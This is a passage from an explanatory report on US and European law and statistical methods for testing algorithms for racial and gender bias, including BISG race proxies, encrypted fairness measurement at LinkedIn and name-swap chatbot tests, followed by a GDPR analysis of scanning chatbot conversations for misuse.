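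The Supreme Court made the law on admissions stricter still in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), which struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court held that admissions are zero-sum, so favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others, and it rejected racial balancing as a goal. A penalty for unequal approval rates is hard to distinguish from racial balancing. The Court still allowed remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, which is roughly the basis Ho and Xiang had recommended.

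In *SFFA*, the Supreme Court interpreted the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds recipients of federal money. The Court did not decide what a private lender or employer may do, but its ruling has made race-conscious programmes by private organisations riskier. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Fearless Fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women probably violated a statute against racial discrimination in private contracts. That statute could also apply to loans, because they are contracts. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that employees from majority groups need no more evidence than other employees to sue under Title VII.

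*SFFA* does not make auditing unlawful, because an audit gives no applicant an advantage. Kim also argued, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), that removing a bias from a model need not count as affirmative action. If the model underrates Black applicants because its training data contain errors about them, correcting the errors gives them no preference. The argument is convincing when the data are wrong, but less so when the data are accurate and the gap in scores reflects real differences in income. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on a fairness constraint in a model, so a cautious company will look for race-neutral changes first.

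### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. Several agencies complied within months. In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining national banks for disparate impact. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

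The CFPB went furthest for lenders, deleting the "effects test" from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact through this test since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change. The new version states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026). The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as drafted. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency itself will no longer use disparate impact under the Act.

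Neither an executive order nor an agency can repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also allows disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs can still bring them under both laws. Disparate-impact liability is more vulnerable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because the Act's text doesn't mention it and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. Since 2024, courts have had no duty to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether they will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

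The change removes much of the car lender's reason to run a test. When an unexplained gap could itself break federal law, a sensible lender wanted to find it before a regulator did. The regulator now holds that a gap alone breaks no federal credit law. The data still create legal risk, because rejected Black applicants could use them to argue that the lender knew it was discriminating, and white applicants could use them to argue that a later change to the model was based on race. A lawyer who considers only federal enforcement would probably advise the lender not to collect the data.

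The new rule may also have weakened the self-test, though this is an inference from how the provisions fit together. A lender may ask about race only to test its compliance with the Act. If disparate impact doesn't violate the Act, a survey designed to find it is arguably not a self-test, and the lender would lose both the permission to ask and the privilege. The lender can reduce this risk by designing the survey to look for disparate treatment, for example by checking whether someone put a variable into the model as a deliberate stand-in for race. Approval rates by group are also relevant evidence of disparate treatment.

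Some reasons to test remain. Applicants have five years to sue under the Act, and a new administration could reverse the rule in that time. States also have their own laws. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case about an automated tool.

### Colorado's law

Colorado tried to require checks for bias, which federal law allowed but did not require. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differential impact as well as differential treatment. Deployers would also have had to carry out impact assessments. Under the act, using a system solely for self-testing to detect discrimination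 would not have counted as discrimination.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the government's two equal protection arguments. The first is that liability for disparate impact compels companies to discriminate, because they must distort their models' outputs to avoid being held liable. The second is that the act authorised discrimination by exempting systems used only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

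The argument about compulsion matters more for monitoring, because it would threaten every law that holds companies responsible for unintended gaps. Justice Scalia had predicted such a conflict in *Ricci*. But a company can sometimes close a gap without treating people differently by race, as the car lender does by no longer penalising anyone for moving house. The argument assumes otherwise, so it is stronger where no neutral change works and the company must either accept the gap or adjust for race.

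The legislature changed the law before any court had ruled on either argument. A judge suspended enforcement on 27 April (Gibson 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills 2026) reported that the litigation was continuing and that the state's attorney general had scheduled a hearing on rules for the new act.

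The replacement law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Deployers must now tell people when an automated system materially influenced a decision against them, and how to find out more. This may help someone whose income the system got wrong, but it does little to reveal bias, because a rejected applicant learns about only one decision and can't compare approval rates between groups.

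The law firm Goodwin expects many companies to test anyway. Under the new act, developers and deployers are each liable for their own share of the fault in a discrimination case, and neither can shift that liability to the other by contract. A developer could use good test results to show that it took care. The prediction is plausible for a large developer with corporate customers, but less so for a small deployer that has never faced a claim.

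### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool in hiring unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group. For the screening system that passed 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. Federal guidelines have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and keep using the tool. The auditor must use data that candidates supplied themselves, or test data if there is too little of it. The city does not accept race estimated from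 names.

Few employers seem to publish audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool is not covered, so the published audits may show better ratios than are typical.

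The city has done little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is not surprising, because candidates can't easily tell when an employer has used a tool without announcing it.

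The law shows that American employers can lawfully collect these data and give them to an independent auditor. Its weakness is that employers can easily avoid the audit.

### Faces as biometric data

In the United States, privacy law is the main obstacle to bias tests that need people's faces. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that IBM's software misjudged the sex of about a third of darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs from Flickr, to give researchers more varied data for making face recognition fairer. IBM had added measurements of each face, such as the distances between its features, and estimates of skin colour, age and sex.

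The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but nobody had asked the people in them. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Act has no exception for bias research. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM in 2020, and then sued Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst for obtaining the dataset.

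In September 2020 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the main claims against IBM to proceed. Amazon and Microsoft won their cases in October 2022 because a federal judge in Seattle found that their conduct had not taken place primarily in Illinois, whose law does not apply outside the state. Both companies had looked at the dataset and decided it was unsuitable for their purposes. The judge did not hold that wanting to reduce bias excuses a company from getting consent.

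A company can still build a face dataset for monitoring with signed releases, but it will be smaller and more expensive, and the people who agree to take part may not resemble the public. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery per company for repeated collection, which reduces the potential damages, though they could still be enormous for a dataset of a million faces.

### State privacy laws and bias tests

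Most state privacy laws have little effect on the tests described here. Outside California, they generally exclude job applicants and employees, and most exempt banks and other financial institutions that federal privacy rules already cover. They matter more for a shop, dating app or chatbot company that wants to compare how its system treats different groups of customers. These laws usually class race, but not sex, as sensitive data, so the company needs the customer's consent for data on race.

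Maryland's privacy act is unusual in mentioning bias tests. It bans collecting or using personal data in a way that unlawfully discriminates, but exempts a company's "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination." The exemption doesn't apply to the act's "strictly necessary" rule for sensitive data, so a company that asks customers their race for a bias test would still need one of the act's general exceptions, such as the one for complying with other laws.

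Virginia's act, which many states have copied, lets companies use data for internal research to improve or repair their products. It has no exemption specifically for bias tests, but repairing a biased model fits the research exception fairly well. A company could probably rely on this exception for data it already holds, as long as it used no more than the test required.

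## Estimating bias without holding sensitive data

The American car lender generally can't ask applicants their race, but it has their surnames and addresses. In the United States, these predict race well enough that lenders and regulators have long used them to look for bias. The predictions are often wrong about individuals, though, and the errors can make a racial gap look smaller or larger than it is. Other methods leave the sensitive data with someone else or test the system on invented people.

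### From a surname to a probability

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed to study racial disparities in health care. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains the version that the agency used to examine lenders. An analyst looks up the applicant's surname in a Census Bureau list of 151,671 names, which gives the share of people with each name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Of Americans called Smith, for example, 73 percent are non-Hispanic white. The analyst then looks up the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood and combines the two using Bayes' theorem:

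P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over all groups r′]

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in area g. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities for all groups add up to one.

Suppose everyone is either white or Black, and 75 percent of people with an applicant's surname are white and 25 percent are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white adults and 6 in 100,000 of its Black adults. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate per 100,000 gives 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for white and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.5 / (0.75 + 1.5), or about 67 percent. The analyst can label the applicant Black, or count the applicant as two-thirds of a Black applicant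 and one-third of a white one.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race to test a version that also uses first names. By their counts, it labelled 81 percent of voters correctly, but the share was 91 percent for white voters, 79 percent for Hispanic voters, 65 percent for Black voters and 57 percent for Asian voters. It labelled almost a third of Black voters as white.

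The method does worst on small groups, which Greengard and Gelman (2023) also found in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. One reason is the source data. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

### How wrong labels distort a gap

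Group 1 is the minority and group 0 is the majority. Let p be the share of people labelled group 1 who really belong to it, and q the share of people labelled group 0 who really belong to group 1. The lender approves a share a₁ of group 1 and a share a₀ of group 0. We assume for now that, within each true group, the lender approves people at the same rate whichever label the proxy gave them.

The approval rate among people labelled group 1 is then p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀. Among people labelled group 0 it is q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀. Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

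measured gap = (p − q) × (a₁ − a₀)

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by p − q, and p − q equals 1 only if every label is right. Under this assumption, a proxy that is better than chance but imperfect always understates the gap.

Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of the 200 applicants in group 1 and 70 percent of the 800 in group 0. The proxy labels 120 members of group 1 correctly and labels the other 80 as group 0. It also labels 30 members of group 0 as group 1. Then p, the share of people labelled group 1 who belong to group 1, is 120 out of 150, or 0.8. The share of people labelled group 0 who belong to group 1, q, is 80 out of 850, or about 0.09. The lender approves 93 of the 150 people labelled group 1 (62 percent) and 587 of the 850 labelled group 0 (69 percent). The measured gap is therefore about 7 percentage points, while the true gap is 10.

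In the North Carolina data, p is about 0.74 and q is about 0.10 when Black voters are compared with everyone else. With a proxy of that accuracy, the measured gap would be only about 63 percent of the true gap.

But the assumption often fails. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on another race-inference model, cites research showing that BISG often mistakes members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods for white people, and these are the people a lender is most likely to approve. Suppose the lender approves 50 percent of the 120 members of group 1 whom the proxy labelled correctly and 75 percent of the 80 whom it labelled group 0. Group 1's overall approval rate is still 60 percent, so the true gap is still 10 points. But the lender has approved 81 of the 150 people labelled group 1 (54 percent) and 599 of the 850 labelled group 0 (70.5 percent), so the measured gap is about 16.5 points.

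Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance. They assigned each voter the average premium that insurers quoted for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. By this measure, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Wrong labels alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the gap they measured with the proxy was $3.42. This may be an unusually bad case, because the premiums and the proxy both depend on where people live.

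Weighting each applicant by their probability of belonging to each racial group, instead of assigning them to one, avoids an arbitrary cut-off. But it assumes that approval does not depend on race among applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood. If Black applicants earn less than white neighbours with the same surname, and are approved less often as a result, the estimate will be wrong.

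### How far the true gap could be from the estimate

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that more data of the same kind will not reveal the exact gap in lending decisions between racial groups. A lender's files link names and addresses to decisions, and the census links names and addresses to race, but nothing links race to decisions. Many different gaps are consistent with both sets of records, so the paper calculates the largest and smallest possible ones.

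In the first version of the example, the lender approved 93 of the 150 people labelled group 1. Suppose it knows that 120 of the 150 really belong to group 1, but not which ones. Then between 63 and 93 of the approvals went to members of group 1, because at most 30 could have gone to members of group 0. The lender also approved 587 of the 850 people labelled group 0. Of those 850, 80 belong to group 1, and the lender may have approved anywhere from none to all 80 of them.

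Group 1 therefore received between 63 and 173 approvals, a rate of 31.5 to 86.5 percent. The rest of the lender's 680 approvals went to group 0. The true gap in approval rates could be from 46 percentage points against group 1 to 23 points in its favour. In the second version, it could be from 53 points against group 1 to 16 points in its favour.

These are extreme cases, and nobody would expect the lender to have rejected every member of group 1 whom the proxy missed. A lender can also narrow the range by treating each combination of surname and neighbourhood separately, because there is little uncertainty about combinations in which nearly everyone belongs to one group. But Kallus and colleagues got wide ranges when they tried their method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies because the records had no surnames. The ranges contained the true gaps, which the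 researchers knew from applicants' own answers, but also contained zero.

Such uncertainty matters when money depends on the estimate. The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans in 2013, and Republican congressional staff later called the agency's work "junk science". That criticism is too harsh when regulators use BISG to decide which lenders to investigate, but fairer when they use it to calculate what a lender owes. Xin and colleagues also recommend treating proxy tests as a diagnostic tool, and note that Colorado and New York now contemplate such tests for insurers.

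### Group totals from a statistics office

The Dutch student-grant case shows how an auditor can use real data on origin without seeing any individual's origin. The grant agency, DUO, chose which students to check based on their education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Until 2024, the evidence of ethnic bias rested on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024, the national statistics office gave DUO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit aggregate figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students at each stage of the process.

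The statistics office had data on where the students and their parents were born. It gave DUO and the auditors only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that the risk profile labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's staff then selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed much of the bias, because the manual selection that followed made it considerably worse. The auditors found no sign that prejudice among individual officials was the cause, and pointed out that work instructions, such as one exempting student houses from visits, could also produce bias.

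The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The totals could not show whether students with a migration background also misused the grant more often, because DUO had checked them much more and its random sample was too small. The figures count as Dutch anyone whose parents were both born in the Netherlands, so they can't show bias against the grandchildren of migrants.

This method gives much better evidence than surnames do, but it requires a statistics office that holds the right data and agrees to help. It was also slow in this case, as DUO had used the risk profile since 2012.

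Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried a method that needs no data on origin. Their software sorts people into clusters that the algorithm treats differently. In the worst-treated cluster, the algorithm labelled 50 percent of students as high risk, compared with 3 and 19 percent in the other two. The statistics office's totals suggested that 41 percent of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 percent in the others.

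This result is less impressive than it looks because the software sorted students by the same three facts that the algorithm used to score them, so it was bound to recover much of the scoring rule. Only the totals showed that the rule affected students with a non-European background most. Clustering can help an auditor decide where to look, but as Holstege and colleagues say, it cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

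### Comparing encrypted records

A company can also split the work so that none of its teams sees both race and results for the same person. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this to test its ranking systems. Its responsible AI team estimates members' race with BISG, and a product team has data on how the system ranked members or how well it served them.

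1. Each team scrambles its member IDs with its own secret key and has the other team scramble them again. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so the same member ends up with the same code in both files. The responsible AI team matches the files by these codes and then deletes the codes.
2. The product team encrypts its results in a way that allows others to add them up without reading them. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's race probabilities and adds up the products for each group.
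3. The product team decrypts only these sums and calculates an average for each group.

The responsible AI team thus never sees the results, and the product team sees them without seeing anyone's race probabilities. This is secure two-party computation, the simplest case of secure multi-party computation. The responsible AI team does briefly hold a readable table of members and their race probabilities at the start, but deletes it after encrypting the data.

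Even with encryption, someone can learn about a person by comparing the results of several tests. If an average changes after one person leaves the group, the change reveals something about that person. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise, so that any given result is almost as likely with or without any one person's data.

Noise distorts figures for small groups the most. Suppose it typically changes a count by five people. If the lender approved 120 of 200 applicants, the noise moves the approval rate by 2.5 points. If it approved 12 of 20, the same noise moves the rate by 25 points.

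LinkedIn adds noise at an earlier stage. It randomly changes about 5 percent of the answers members gave about their race in a voluntary survey before using them. If 10,000 members answer and 50 of them are Native American, about 47 will keep that label, but about 105 other people will receive it by chance, so most people with the label will not be Native American. An analyst who knows how often answers change can correct for this on average, but the corrected figure will still be very rough. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this level of noise would give fairly weak protection by itself, and they rely mostly on encryption and deletion.

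LinkedIn's design differs from Meta's and Airbnb's. Meta uses BISG to check who sees its advertisements, but adds noise to the totals instead of to each person's answer. Airbnb checks whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. It gets its estimates of race from another company, and instead of adding noise it makes each guest's record indistinguishable from several others. Meta and Airbnb both bring in outside organisations to help with the calculation. Both of LinkedIn's teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust that the teams keep their data apart.

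LinkedIn reports low bias in the two systems it describes, one that recommends items to members and one that ranks members. For the recommendation system, LinkedIn compared six racial and ethnic groups. For the ranking system, six groups would have left too few cases to compare, so LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. This second test would not detect bias if the system ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high by similar amounts.

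In both tests, LinkedIn looks for groups whose margins of error don't overlap. This is a demanding standard for finding bias, because two groups can differ significantly even when their margins overlap a little. The results are better evidence against large gaps than against small ones.

### Surveys and invented data

Companies can ask people which group they belong to instead of guessing, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn's survey covers only about 6 percent of its American members. The company tried to correct statistically for differences between those who answered and those who didn't, but it dropped the method because it could tell which group a system disadvantaged but not reliably by how much. A bigger survey would help only if it also reached the kinds of people who had not answered before.

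A small survey is more useful alongside a proxy. The car lender could ask a few hundred applicants their race as part of a self-test and compare their answers with the proxy's labels. This would give it estimates of p and q for its own customers. More importantly, it would show whether the lender approves people at a higher rate when the proxy misses them than when it identifies them correctly, which the lender can't learn from the census or its own files. If the people who answer aren't typical of its applicants, these estimates will be wrong too.

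Invented records expose nobody, but they can't show what happened to real applicants, so they are more useful for checking the test itself. Osoba and colleagues invented 40,000 searches with gaps of known size and ran them through LinkedIn's encrypted system to check that it measured the gaps correctly. Any company that uses such a system should do the same, because nobody can find a mistake by looking at the encrypted records.

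### Changing the name in a chatbot prompt

Chatbot companies usually don't know their users' race, but a chatbot may know their first names, and ChatGPT can remember them between conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI tested whether the name affects the answers. They had the chatbot answer the first messages of real chats as if each user had a different name. Another language model then compared the answers and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype.

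For example, when GPT-4o-mini was given the prompt "What is 44:4" before its final training, its answer to "Melissa" described 44:4 as a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer to "Anthony" related it to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After the final training, both answers were that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across four models, the final training reduced such biases by a factor of roughly 3 to 12.

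In the finished models, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of the pairs of answers to random English prompts. The rate varied by task, and for the older GPT-3.5-turbo it was above 2 percent when users asked for a story. Every other model stayed below 1 percent on all tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. Their figures for racial stereotypes are less reliable, because human raters agreed with the language model less often about race than about gender.

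OpenAI did not need to know any user's real sex or race for this test, but it did need their chats. It limited the intrusion by removing identifying details and using software to make the comparisons. Companies also use software to summarise large numbers of chats when they look for misuse. The test's human raters saw only chats from public datasets. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the same chats, but they can apply the method to their own prompts.

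A test that changes only the user's name can't detect bias tied to how people write or what they ask about, which may differ between groups. If a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect, "Emily" and "Lakisha" will get the same poor answer to the same message in that dialect. The test also covers only the first message, because a different answer would have led the user to write something else next.

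### Whether a guess is itself sensitive data

Using a proxy to avoid collecting sensitive data can look self-defeating, because the company ends up with a file of guesses about people's race. The file may include guesses about people who declined to state their race in a survey. A wrong guess can also harm the person it describes if someone later uses it to decide how to treat them.

In Europe the objection is also legal. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR also protects sensitive facts that others can deduce, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. A file of names with estimated ethnicities would very probably qualify. A European company therefore can't use a proxy to get around Article 9, and encrypting the file doesn't help, because creating and encrypting it are both processing. Article 9 doesn't cover totals from a statistics office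 if they identify nobody. Article 4a of the AI Act requires companies to try such anonymous data first if it would be effective.

American law is less strict about inferring race. Regulation B limits what lenders may ask applicants, and federal banking regulators have themselves used proxies to estimate race. Lenders already have applicants' surnames and addresses, and the CFPB published its code for estimating race from them, so anyone with a customer list can produce the same estimates. But estimates stored permanently in a customer database are much easier to misuse than a calculation someone would have to run deliberately. They are also a poor guide to any one person's race. According to a report cited by Auto Finance News, Marc Elliott, who helped create the estimation method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), said that it is meant to compare large groups and that guessing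 one person's race is an "inherently harder question".

LinkedIn makes the estimates only when it needs them, never stores them in readable form, and never assigns anyone to a single race. It rejected an earlier design that would have kept an encrypted table of estimates. The current design addresses most of the risk of later misuse, but not the complaint that nobody asked the members. Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn leaves residents of some US states out of its tests because of local privacy laws, so it does not check whether its systems treat those members fairly by race.

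## Scanning individual conversations for misuse

A provider that wants to find someone misusing its chatbot has to examine what that person typed, whereas a bias test can often use group totals. In both Europe and the United States, providers have more legal freedom to scan conversations with their own chatbots than messages between people.

### From a message to a ban

Suppose a man in Lyon asks a chatbot how to install tracking software on his ex-wife's phone without her noticing, and mentions that she takes medication for depression.

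A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, scores the exchange for signs of stalking. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, point out that scanning changes the purpose of the processing from answering the user to identifying risks. Under the GDPR, the provider therefore needs a legal basis for the scan as well as for the answer.

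If the score passes a threshold, the system attaches a flag. The flag is new personal data because it records that the company suspects the user of misuse.

Choosing the threshold is partly a privacy decision. Suppose that 100 chats in a million are real requests for help with stalking, and that the classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1 percent of the innocent chats. Reviewers would have to read about 1,090 chats, and only about 1 in 12 would be a real request. With a higher threshold, the classifier might catch 60 real requests and wrongly flag 100 innocent chats. Far fewer innocent people would have a stranger read their chats, but 40 requests would go unnoticed instead of 10.

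Next, a reviewer may read the chat and learn about the ex-wife's depression. In Europe, this human review is a more serious intrusion than the automated scan, and the provider has to justify it separately. No general American statute limits which employees may read users' chats, though a company's own privacy promises may.

Finally, the provider can refuse the request, warn the man or ban him. A refusal needs no lasting record. A ban affects him more, and if software alone imposes it, Article 22 of the GDPR may apply, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a chatbot he uses for recipes would hardly qualify, but losing one he depends on for work might. Having a reviewer with real power to overturn the ban takes it outside Article 22, but European law also makes it harder to have a person read the chat.

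### When the chatbot belongs to a business customer

On a consumer account, the provider deals with the man directly and is the controller of his data. If he had typed the same question into a phone company's help chatbot, the phone company would be the controller, and the AI provider would normally be its processor, which may use the data only on the phone company's instructions. But if the provider scans the chat to enforce its own usage rules, it is choosing the purpose, so it is probably a controller for the scan and needs its own legal basis. The provider also can't ban the man, because he has no account with it, so it has to rely on the phone company to act.

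Business contracts can also limit scanning. When businesses use OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and answers. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but must then make sure their own users follow the rules.

OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material when customers upload them, and holds suspected cases for manual review even under zero data retention. It can also withdraw the privacy options from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under another arrangement, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs for automated checks, and no person reads it unless the law requires it. This protects the phone company's customers from curious reviewers, but it also removes the person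 most likely to notice a false alarm, such as a crime novelist flagged as a stalker.

### The legitimate interests test for one chat

The provider will usually rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for scanning and reviewing the man's chat. Keeping its product from helping stalkers is a real and lawful interest. However, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a social network cannot, in principle, justify collecting data on the grounds that it helps the police fight crime, which is unrelated to its business. The provider should therefore define its purpose as preventing misuse of its service rather than gathering evidence.

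The scan and the review must also be necessary. Refusing the request without flagging it would be less intrusive, but it would not reveal that the man had rephrased his question five times until he got an answer. Flagging is therefore easy enough to defend, and so is human review where the software can't distinguish a stalker from a novelist. The reviewer needs to see the exchange about the phone, but probably not the man's name or his chats about tax.

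The provider then balances the interests, considering how sensitive the chat is, what may happen to the man, and whether he could reasonably expect someone to read it. That expectation depends largely on how clearly the provider told him. His ex-wife's interests count both for and against the review, because it may protect her but also exposes her depression to a stranger. If the notice is clear and the reviewer doesn't see names, the balance probably favours the provider.

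But suppose the classifier also flags a woman who asks how to find out whether her husband has put tracking software on her phone. She has done nothing wrong, and has more to lose if the chat leaks. The provider can't tell her chat from a stalker's until someone reads it, so it has to justify its review of flagged chats as a whole, and the share of false alarms becomes part of the legal argument. It's easier to defend reading 160 chats to find 60 stalkers than reading 1,090 to find 90.

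Users can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, but the provider may continue if it has compelling grounds. It should usually have such grounds for misuse scanning, because the scanning would do little to detect misuse if suspected stalkers could opt out.

The pending changes to the GDPR would make this first requirement easier to meet. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb objects that the text the member states approved in October would automatically treat companies as having an overriding legitimate interest when they process personal data in the context of AI. That may overstate the change. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Article 6 would remain the legal basis and people would keep their right to object. The law firm Taylor Wessing read the Commission's original draft as still requiring companies to balance the interests in each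 case.

### Health and politics in ordinary chats

A provider that passes the legitimate interests test must also comply with Article 9, because the man's chat contains health data about his ex-wife. He can't consent for her, and no EU law authorises general misuse scanning on grounds of substantial public interest.

The Court of Justice made scanning conversations harder in the *Meta* case. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set when it contains even one sensitive item, and any large collection of chats contains thousands. Taken literally, the ruling would also stop a chatbot from answering a user who mentions his depression, since the chatbot has to process that remark to reply.

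Providers have two main arguments for a narrower reading. The first is that the classifier is meant to detect stalking, not to infer anything about anyone's health. The European Data Protection Board accepted similar reasoning about security cameras in 2019. It advised that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special category data if the operator isn't using it to infer anything about health. The second argument relies on *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), in which the Court of Justice held that a search engine has to comply with Article 9 only within its powers and capabilities, and does not have to check every web page for sensitive data in advance.

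Both arguments work fairly well for a quick automated scan, but they are weaker once a reviewer reads the remark about depression and copies it into a case file. They fail for a monitor meant to find suicidal users or political extremists, because it searches for health data or political opinions on purpose. A provider therefore has a weaker legal position when looking for users at risk of suicide than when looking for fraudsters, although many people would consider suicide the better reason to look. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting.

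In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for processing sensitive data "in the context of the development and operation" of AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a company would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, and remove any it found in its datasets, system or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The article criticises the disproportionate effort clause as an open-ended loophole.

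The exception might help with the stalking classifier. Running a misuse monitor is arguably part of operating an AI system, and Taylor Wessing's explanation of the proposal mentions monitoring datasets. But Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points to a recital about sensitive data in training, testing and validation datasets, or retained in the AI system, and a folder of flagged chats is none of these. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU also limits the exception to companies that do not aim to process sensitive data but end up with some, which would exclude the suicide monitor. Even for the stalking classifier, the condition about third parties would make it hard to share an unedited chat with anyone outside the company.

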